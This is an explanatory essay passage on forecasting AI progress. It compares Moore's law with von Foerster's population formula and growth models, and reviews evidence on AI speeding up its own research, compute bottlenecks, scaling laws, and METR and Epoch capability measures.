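*Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a passage from the study reporting that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two laws are hard to tell apart because production often grows exponentially. If x grows exponentially at a rate g, then x^(−b) shrinks exponentially at a rate bg, and Wright's law predicts the same exponential decline as Moore's. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

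Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, and production doubles every two years. If production slows to one doubling every four years, costs will fall half as fast under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law. If Wright's law holds, further declines in the cost of compute therefore depend on customers continuing to buy more chips.

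In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used data on 53 technologies to work out how quickly forecasts of this kind become unreliable. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which it falls by an average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year.

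In the simplest version, each year's shock is independent and has a standard deviation of K. A forecast τ years ahead is wrong for two reasons. The future shocks add up, contributing a variance of K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the average rate from only m past changes, and that error grows with every year of the forecast, contributing K²τ²/m. The total is:

variance of the forecast error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

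The table gives one standard deviation of error as a factor, for yearly shocks of about 10 per cent (K = 0.1).

| Years ahead | Rate estimated from 5 yearly changes | Rate estimated from 50 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

With a short record, most of the error in a long forecast comes from not knowing the average rate. Five yearly changes give a reasonable forecast for a few years ahead but a poor one for twenty. Farmer and Lafond's full model lets one year's shock affect the next, which can make the errors larger. In their hindcasts, errors for many technologies and horizons followed the single distribution they had derived, so a forecaster can estimate in advance how far to trust a trend.

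But the formula assumes that the average rate never changes. In computing, it changed around 1944 and again around 1985. A forecaster in 1940 working from a long, steady record would have calculated a narrow range of error and been wrong by many orders of magnitude within a few decades. Hindcasts give a fair idea of how much growth varies around a stable trend. They are much less informative about breaks in the trend, which people who forecast transformative AI are usually predicting.

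### Physical limits

Physics limits how fast a computer can run, but that limit is far above the speed of current chips. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limit for one kilogram of matter. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If E is the energy of the whole kilogram, mc², the limit is about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. A leading AI chip performs about 10^15. If that speed doubled every two years, it would take more than two centuries to reach the limit.

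Nobody could build Lloyd's computer, which would have to turn all of its matter into energy and would behave like a nuclear explosion. The limits on chips like today's are much nearer. Forethought estimates another millionfold improvement in energy efficiency, which is twenty doublings, or about forty years at one doubling every two years. In 1975 Moore named two more limits, the charge on the electron and the size of atoms, and thought chips were still far from both.

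None of these figures can be used to predict when growth will slow. Clock speeds stalled because of heat and leaking current, long before they approached any fundamental limit. Chip development could also stall if the next factory costs more than its owner can earn back. A distant physical limit only rebuts the argument that physics must soon stop exponential growth.

### What carries over to AI

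Moore's law shows that exponential growth can last for decades, which refutes the simplest objection to exponential forecasts. Transistor counts doubled more than 25 times in about fifty years, through several changes of technology and despite repeated predictions that the end was near. Moore's original forecast covered only ten years. A forecaster who projects an exponential trend in AI over one or two decades is not assuming anything unprecedented.

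However, Moore's law describes one of AI's inputs. A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make an AI system twice as capable, and evidence about how capability rises with compute has to come from AI systems themselves.

The comparison is also limited because effort has grown at different rates in the two fields. The semiconductor industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold. Korinek estimates that leading AI companies have tripled their spending on compute every year, which amounts to an 18-fold increase in less than three years. Compute and research are different expenses, but a trend that relies on such rapid growth in spending cannot be assumed to last as long as Moore's law did.

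The last difficulty is hindsight, because people cite Moore's law knowing that it lasted. Nobody in 1965 could have known that transistor counts would keep doubling into the 2020s while clock speeds stalled in the 2000s. A fair comparison for AI would include the trends that stopped or never took off. Even the databases behind the hindcasts probably over-represent successful technologies, since abandoned ones seldom leave long cost records.

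Bloom and colleagues provide comparisons from agriculture and health. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1960 and roughly doubled by 2015, while transistor counts doubled more than 20 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort on these crops rose too, in some cases more than 20-fold. Life expectancy has grown linearly rather than exponentially. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. For women in whichever country leads the world, it has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840, a trend more than twice as old as Moore's law.

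## What population growth shows, and whether AI can drive its own growth

People who expect exponential progress in AI sometimes cite population growth as well as Moore's law. Transistors can't design more transistors, so chipmakers kept transistor counts doubling by putting more researchers to work every year. A population grows without this kind of outside help because children grow up and have children of their own.

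If b is the number of births per person per year and d the number of deaths, a population of N people changes at the rate:

dN/dt = (b − d) · N

While the birth rate b and the death rate d stay constant, the population grows exponentially at the rate b − d. Our World in Data currently estimates 132 million births and 63 million deaths a year. In a population of 8.3 billion, b is therefore about 1.6 per cent and d about 0.8 per cent, so the population grows by about 0.8 per cent a year.

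In nature, b and d seldom stay constant for long. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, but crowding then slows their growth, so their numbers follow an S-curve. Humans looked like an exception, because for centuries their numbers grew faster as the world filled up.

### The doomsday forecast

In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

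Their explanation was that people can communicate. Fruit flies compete for the same food, whereas people form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at overcoming whatever nature puts in its way. Von Foerster and his colleagues therefore let the growth rate rise with the population:

growth rate = a · N^(1/k)

Here a and k are constants, and the solution is:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

K is another constant, and t₀ is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. If k is 1, this is the ordinary hyperbolic curve.

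They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and it typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent. The 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The exact day was chosen for show, since the date was uncertain by several years.

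The authors also worked out what earlier rulers could have predicted with the same formula and the evidence of their own time. Charlemagne's estimate would have been within 300 years of the 2026 date, Elizabeth I's within 110 and Napoleon's within 30. The shrinking gaps show closer agreement with the 1960 fit, not greater accuracy, since nobody yet knew what would happen in 2026. The date was also less certain than the stated uncertainty suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a doomsday around 2100 fits the data reasonably well if k is 1.17 instead of 0.99.

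The table compares the formula's values with the actual population. Most of the dates are the milestones listed in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1927 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 2000 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
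| 2022 | 8.0 | 37 |
| January 2026 | 8.3 | 205 |

For more than thirty years, the population was ahead of the formula's predictions. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the population began to fall behind around 1993.

But the acceleration had ended long before that. The growth rate peaked in 1963 at 2.28 per cent a year, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population*, which uses United Nations figures. The formula required about 1.55 per cent that year. This surplus kept the population above the curve for decades, even though the growth rate was falling when the formula required it to rise. Anyone checking the forecast against the growth rate would have seen the problem much sooner than someone checking it against the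 size of the population, which made the forecast look good for thirty years after its main assumption had failed.

### The population in 2026

United Nations figures reproduced by StatisticsTimes put the world population at 8.27 billion on 1 January 2026, with a projected increase of about 69 million, or 0.83 per cent, over the year. At that rate, it would reach roughly 8.33 billion on 13 November. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 8.2 billion in July.

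Simple projections from 1963, when there were about 3.2 billion people, would have fared as follows.

| Projection from 1963 | Population in November 2026 (billions) |
|---|---|
| Linear, adding 73 million a year | 7.8 |
| Exponential, at 2.28 per cent a year | 13.4 |
| Von Foerster's formula | Infinite |
| Actual | 8.3 |

The linear forecast was easily the best. In *The World's Population Hasn't Grown Exponentially for at Least Half a Century*, Boucher (2018), who used to teach students about the threat of exponential population growth, noticed that the population had grown linearly over that period. The number of people added each year peaked at about 94 million in 1990, so growth has since been slower than linear.

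By contrast, linear and exponential projections from 1900 both give less than half the actual population in 2026, because growth later sped up. Population is therefore a poor example for showing that one curve is generally right.

### Why growth slowed

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The economic demographer Dean Spears argued that the formula did not account for the source of the growth. Better nutrition, sanitation and medicine had kept more children alive, while families had not been having many more of them. Once most children survive, death rates have little further to fall, and parents tend to have fewer children.

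The average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The population is still growing because people are living longer and the large generations born earlier are now having children. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that stabilising the population would require cutting the birth rate roughly in half, and imagined a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat". The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, without any such worldwide mechanism.

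Demographers disagree about when population growth will end. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the Census Bureau expects 10.6 billion in 2092. A newer American analysis suggests a much earlier peak of 9 billion in 2056 on current trends, according to Vedomosti's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026). IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that the analysis also found humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself. These are forecasts too, and the demographer Peter McDonald told ABC News that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead.

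### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's formula failed as a forecast, but it had described a long stretch of history surprisingly well, and economists wanted to know why. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer replaced the vague idea of coalitions with a definite economic mechanism. His model starts with output, which depends on technology A and population N, while the amount of land stays fixed:

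output = A · N^α

The exponent α is less than 1, because more people working the same land each produce less. Dividing by N gives income per person:

income per person = A · N^(α−1)

Kremer then assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that people have more surviving children whenever income is above subsistence, until the larger population brings income back down. If subsistence income is m, the population settles at:

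N = (A / m)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology therefore makes the population larger rather than richer. Finally, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people produce new ideas twice as fast:

growth rate of A = c · N

The population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its own growth rate is:

growth rate of N = c · N / (1−α)

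This rate is proportional to N, which makes the growth hyperbolic. Every step in the loop is necessary. If people invented things but didn't have more children as a result, N would stay the same and technology would grow only exponentially.

Kremer compared the prediction with population estimates going back a million years and found that growth had been roughly proportional to population for most of that time. He also used a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed faster. By 1500 there were about five people per square kilometre in Eurasia and Africa, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia, while the inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out.

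The ranking is what Kremer's model predicts, but it covers only five places, and estimates for Tasmania are too uncertain to show whether it was more densely populated than Australia. Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, so with so few cases it is hard to tell how much of its lead came from having more inventors.

### Jumps or a smooth curve

Robin Hanson interprets the same history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output with separate periods of exponential growth. In his fit, the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years when they lived by farming, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution.

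The shift to farming sped growth up almost 280-fold, and the shift to industry about 60-fold. Another jump of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson considered this weak evidence that a new growth mode might begin within the next century. His assumption that brain emulations would make the economy double every month fits this pattern.

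David Roodman instead fitted a smooth curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. He used a version of the hyperbolic formula that allows for random shocks, which matter because they change the level of output and hence all later growth. In his median projection, output reached infinity in 2047. Roodman did not believe this would literally happen, but he took the result as a sign that the economy might be less stable over the long run than steady recent growth suggests.

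In Hanson's model, growth stays at the industrial rate until a new growth mode begins, so a slow decade is little evidence of when the next jump will come. In Roodman's, growth should already be speeding up, but in recent decades it has been slower than the fitted curve predicts.

The historical data can't settle which is right, because most of them are guesses. Published estimates of the population in the year 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million. Von Foerster's formula gives only 95 million, yet it closely matched the estimates he had collected. Output figures for ancient times aren't independent evidence, since economists usually calculate them by multiplying a population estimate by an assumed income near subsistence. A curve fitted to two thousand or twelve thousand years of output is therefore fitted mostly to uncertain population estimates, with good measurements only at the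 end of the period.

Those good measurements cover the period when the loop stopped working. Richer people now have fewer children, so additional output no longer produces more inventors in the way Kremer's basic model requires. Kremer knew this and included an extension in which population growth falls once incomes are high enough. In an essay carried by the SSC Podcast (2019), Scott Alexander describes the change as the cancellation of a singularity. He suggests that AI could reverse it, because money could buy more artificial researchers even if it doesn't lead to more people.

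### When a product helps make more of itself

Alexander's suggestion implies that the comparison with population depends on whether AI can do the work of making more AI. Growth can sustain itself if the thing that grows also produces more of itself, as people did for most of history and transistors never did. AI might meet this condition if it can do AI research.

Passing the test isn't enough to make growth exponential, because discoveries may get harder. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort:

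growth rate of A = c · R · A^(−β)

The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as software improves. If research effort stays constant, growth slows, as it would have for chips. If AI does all the research and its effort rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes c · A^(1−β). Growth is faster than exponential if β is below 1, exponential if β is 1, and slower than exponential if β is above 1.

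For transistor counts, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a β of only about 0.19, so the industry's growth would have been explosive if transistors could have replaced chip researchers. Explosive growth failed to occur because a chip with twice as many transistors didn't do twice as much research, not because of diminishing returns.

For AI, β is much less certain. Wiblin repeats an AI researcher's remark that some year-long tasks from a machine learning PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. He calls this a 365-fold increase in productivity "in some loose sense", yet progress stayed roughly constant. Anthropic's research team also grew from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its research.

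These anecdotes allow a rough estimate of β. If the growth rate stayed constant while effort rose, effort must have risen in proportion to A^β, so β is the logarithm of the factor by which effort rose divided by the logarithm of the factor by which A rose. The table gives β for ten years of progress. The last two columns show β if the number of researchers also grew 10-fold or 100-fold.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Effort up 365-fold | Effort up 3,650-fold | Effort up 36,500-fold |
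|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.85 | 1.18 | 1.52 |
| 3 times | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 10 times | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Most of these values are below 1, the range where AI that did all its own research would produce accelerating growth. But several are close enough to 1 that a modest error would change the conclusion. A 365-fold speed-up on a few tasks overstates the gain in research as a whole, so β could be lower than the table suggests. The calculation also omits the enormous growth in compute for experiments. If researchers needed that compute to find the improvements, counting it as part of their effort would raise β.

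*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites estimates in which doubling research effort usually more than doubled software efficiency, which also means a β below 1 in the formula above. But the estimates come from four fields much narrower than general AI, including computer vision and programs that solve logic problems. The data covered ten years for computer vision and only four for another field, the amount of practice a game-playing system needs. Designing a general AI system may get harder at quite a different rate.

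### What AI contributes to AI research

AI already does much of the work at Anthropic, the company that has published most about AI's role in its own work. According to Wiblin's summary of what Anthropic had reported by mid-2026, its model Claude was writing 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's software, and each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months before. On harder, open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded about 75 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent nine months earlier.

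Writing code is only part of research, which limits how much these gains can speed it up. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose coding used to take 40 per cent of a researcher's time and is now eight times faster. The whole job then goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

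Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate. Anthropic took cases where its researchers thought they had gone in the wrong direction, and found that Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, would have suggested a better one 64 per cent of the time. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the model would have done better only 20 per cent of the time. The first figure makes the model look better because the sample consists of human mistakes. Other AI systems judged which direction was better, though they could see how the research had turned out.

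A later, broader measure comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The increase is very fast, but if the figure represents 26 per cent of the time that research takes, cutting that time to zero would speed up research by at most 35 per cent. AI would have to remove half of the time to double the pace.

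So it isn't surprising that Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration. Its internal capability index, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen steadily for two years before Mythos. Mythos then brought about six months' worth of progress in three months, twice the usual rate. Over the next two months the index returned to its old rate, even though staff were using Mythos heavily in their research.

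Wiblin thinks the jump came mostly from the model's size. According to rumour, Mythos has about five times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, as the previous generation. A company that trains an unusually large model early gets one unusually large improvement, then has to wait for more chips before it can get another. Wiblin acknowledges that two data points two months apart can't settle the matter. Research also takes time to reach a finished model, so two months may be too short to see what Mythos contributed.

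The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. Wiblin thinks Anthropic's evidence is consistent with AI greatly accelerating its own development in 2027 or 2028, but does not justify confidence that it will. The evidence so far fits a feedback loop that is still weak. It also fits the early part of a loop that will become strong, because feedback that depends on the share of work AI can do will have little effect until that share is large.

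### Forecasts that assume faster-than-exponential growth

The AI Futures Project includes this feedback in its forecasts. As AI gets better at coding and choosing experiments, research speeds up, which improves AI further. The group also allows for the time horizon's growth to accelerate even if AI doesn't speed up research. Going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. Also, an AI that could match people on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

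One version of the assumption, from the group's 2025 forecasts, makes each doubling take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction s, all the remaining doublings together take:

total time = T / s

With T = 4 months and s = 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table compares this growth with an ordinary exponential, starting from a horizon of 16 hours.

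| Time horizon | Months, if every doubling takes 4 months | Months, if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 14 | 12 |
| One year of work | 28 | 21 |
| 100 years of work | 54 | 31 |
| Infinite | Never | 40 |

The assumption makes little difference to short forecasts, so several more doublings might not be enough to confirm it. It matters a great deal for the later milestones. If s is 5 per cent instead of 10, the infinite horizon is 80 months away, and existing data cannot reliably distinguish between the two values.

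The date when the curve reaches infinity also doesn't depend on the present horizon. It would be 40 months away even if today's AI could manage only one-hour tasks, as long as the next doubling still took four months. A forecaster who uses this curve in effect chooses the date by choosing s.

The best evidence for acceleration is that the horizon's doubling time was about seven months before mid-2024 and has been about four months since. A single change like this could come from an accelerating process, or from a switch to a faster method followed by a new constant rate, as happened in computing around 1944. Two thousand years of accelerating population growth supported von Foerster's formula, but the acceleration stopped within three years of publication.

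### Compute and data as bottlenecks

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a company had a million artificial researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might be waiting to run their experiments. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that this is why AI is unlikely to take off through better software alone. He also expects a shortage of real-world data, and notes that many of the most important software improvements seem to work only at large scale, so researchers need a lot of computing power to discover or test them.

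The severity of the bottleneck depends on how well extra research labour can replace extra compute. The table compares two assumptions about this as labour rises and compute stays fixed. The middle column multiplies labour by compute and takes the square root. The last column uses their harmonic mean, which puts a ceiling on what labour can achieve alone.

| Increase in research labour | Research speed, if labour can partly replace compute | Research speed, if it mostly can't |
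|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 2.0 times |

Under the first assumption, AI could speed up research tenfold by supplying a hundred times as much labour. Under the second, extra labour could at most double the speed. The later AI Futures model includes compute for experiments as a separate input, so the dispute is over how easily labour and compute can replace each other, not whether compute matters.

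Those who expect strong software feedback can reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments and may find ways to learn from small runs what others learn from large ones. Wiblin reports some evidence against this view. The documentation for Mythos implies that Anthropic considers compute a much more important input to its research than staff numbers.

Erdil admits that his arguments are "not very strong". He sees about a 10 per cent chance that, within ten years, software progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He wrote in April 2025, before AI was doing most of the coding at Anthropic, but he had already assumed that coding would be easier to automate than the rest of a researcher's job.

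He finds a wider loop much more plausible. If AI could do most work in the economy, the extra output could pay for more chips, power stations and data collection, which would make more AI possible. This loop is closer to Kremer's model, in which output supports a larger population of inventors, than to a group of artificial researchers improving their own code. It would also take longer to start, because AI would first have to automate much of the economy.

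Part of that loop already operates through revenue. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent in the year to May 2026, which leaves money for research and more computing. But AI doesn't yet pay for its own expansion. Technology companies were spending perhaps 600 billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026, and he estimates that they would need about the same amount in yearly revenue to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for annualized revenue of just over 200 billion dollars by the end of the year. Investors were covering much of the difference, but chip production still limited how many chips their money could buy.

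## Whether capability grows exponentially or only its inputs do

Computer chess offers one of the longest records of what AI has gained from faster computers. A 2018 post from Princeton CITP tracks the strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. Computing power grew by about 60 per cent a year, or roughly a millionfold in thirty years, and chess algorithms improved at a similar exponential rate. But the programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line.

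These are Elo ratings, the same kind that human players have. The difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win. For a lead of d points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 points gives 91 per cent.

Chess programs gained roughly the same number of rating points with each doubling of computing power, so their strength did not double every 18 months or so, as a direct extrapolation from Moore's law would have predicted. The post uses this to question whether AI that designs better AI must set off an intelligence explosion. Designing machines might be like playing chess, in which case exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would make it only linearly better at designing its successor. Intelligence would then grow in proportion to T log T, where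 T is time, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

The post calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, but Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. Rearranging the formula gives the odds, meaning the expected score divided by the opponent's:

odds = 10^(d/400)

If a chess program gains 40 Elo points a year, it is favored 10 to 1 over its version from ten years ago and 100 to 1 over its version from twenty years ago. Its rating grows linearly, while its odds of beating any fixed opponent grow exponentially. The chess record is good evidence that capability doesn't simply follow computing power, but concluding that capability grew linearly also requires a reason to measure it in points rather than odds.

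### Scaling laws

For language models, researchers have measured the relationship between inputs and results more precisely. Developers train these models to predict the next word of a text, or more exactly the next fragment of a word. They track a model's errors with a number called the loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that the loss falls smoothly as models get larger and train with more data and compute. *Scaling Laws* gives the formula, here written for compute:

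L = (C₀ / C)^α

C is the compute, and C₀ and α are constants that the researchers fitted to their data. This is a power law, in which multiplying the compute by some factor always divides the loss by the same amount. The exponent α for compute was about 0.05, so halving the loss requires multiplying the compute by:

2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

Later versions of the law add a constant, because no model could predict every word of a text. The power law then applies to the rest of the loss, called the reducible error.

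The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that these laws show very poor but predictable returns to compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, which under these laws lowers the loss by only 19 per cent. Better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but Ord argues that they did not change the exponent, so the next improvement still requires the same multiple of compute as the last. He told 80,000 Hours that developers had halved the error once by using a million times the compute, that a second halving would take another millionfold increase, and that "probably it's game over" at a third.

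Because the loss follows a power law in compute, exponential growth in compute still shrinks the loss exponentially, but at a twentieth of the rate. Ord cites estimates that more compute and better algorithms together multiplied effective compute by about 12 each year. At that pace, the loss would halve about every five and a half years.

Ord grants that AI's real-world effects may grow much faster than the technical measures do. The loss doesn't directly measure anything a user cares about. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word, averaged over a text. When the loss of OpenAI's models halved from 6 to 3, that probability typically rose about twentyfold, from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20.

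### Small errors and long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, describe one way in which a small fall in errors can make AI far more useful. Suppose a task has many steps, the AI gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. The longest task it can complete with a success rate of s has this many steps:

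H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

A short test could hardly tell the last two rows apart, although one AI can complete tasks ten times as long as the other.

To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but the accuracy of even the best of one group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones.

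The models also got worse as the task went on, because earlier mistakes in their context made new ones more likely. The formula's assumption of constant accuracy is therefore wrong for these models. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet.

Compounding alone can't reconcile Ord's figures with the progress of recent years. In the formula, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete. If that error rate fell as slowly as the loss, each doubling would take a million times the compute. METR's time horizon doubled about six times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which at that rate would have taken 10^36 times the compute. Developers had far less than that, so errors on the steps of a software task must fall far faster than the loss. One likely reason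 is that developers now also train models directly on problems whose answers a computer can check.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where too few people succeeded, it relies on an expert's estimate, which Nguyen and Fithian put at 29 per cent of the tasks. Each AI then makes about six attempts at every task, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to each AI's results:

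ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b · log₂ T

P is the chance of success, T is the time a human needs, and a and b are constants for that AI. When P is 50 per cent, the left side is zero, which gives:

time horizon = 2^(a/b)

METR measures time horizons at a 50 per cent success rate because, as Wiblin explains, estimates are most precise near the middle of the curve. The 50 per cent is an average across tasks of that length, and an AI's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the mixed group.

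A stricter standard gives much shorter horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes these values from METR's data file.

| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

Between the last two models, the 50 per cent horizon doubled and the 80 per cent horizon barely changed. The estimates are too uncertain to draw a strong conclusion from this difference, since the range for Opus 4.6 at 50 per cent runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the whole record.

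The table also tests the compounding formula. If the chance of error per step were constant, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), but it is between about a fifth and a tenth. Failures therefore depend a good deal on the task, not only on random errors at each step, which makes it hard to predict how long a task AI can complete very reliably. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton whose estimate of the task length AI can complete 99 per cent of the time differs from METR's by a factor of 20.

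### Doubling times and the measurement ceiling

The horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four around mid-2024. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) gives 131 days using its second set of tasks, a fifth less than the 165 days measured with the first set. The models were largely the same, so changing the tasks was enough to shorten the doubling time. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

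METR also fitted curves to the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, though another group has since fitted one to the same horizons.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended. Relying on The Information's coverage of the update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including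 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The drop in doubling time from about four months to 3.6 is weak evidence of acceleration, because METR changed the tasks again.

### How Epoch builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers a wider range of abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 per cent. But many models have taken several benchmarks, so their results can link an old test to a new one, much as shared opponents make it possible to compare two chess players who have never met. The formula is:

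score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues estimated these values together from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

This is the Elo formula with a benchmark as the opponent. Each equal increase in C multiplies the odds, score / (1 − score), by the same factor, so a straight line on the ECI means the odds grow exponentially.

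The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. For example, adding 100 to every model's capability C and every benchmark's difficulty D leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues placed zero at the difficulty of a common-sense test called WinoGrande, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. On that scale, GPT-4 is at about 126.

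One number can't describe a model completely. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. The formula still predicts most scores well. The capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year on the original scale.

### The same progress on two scales

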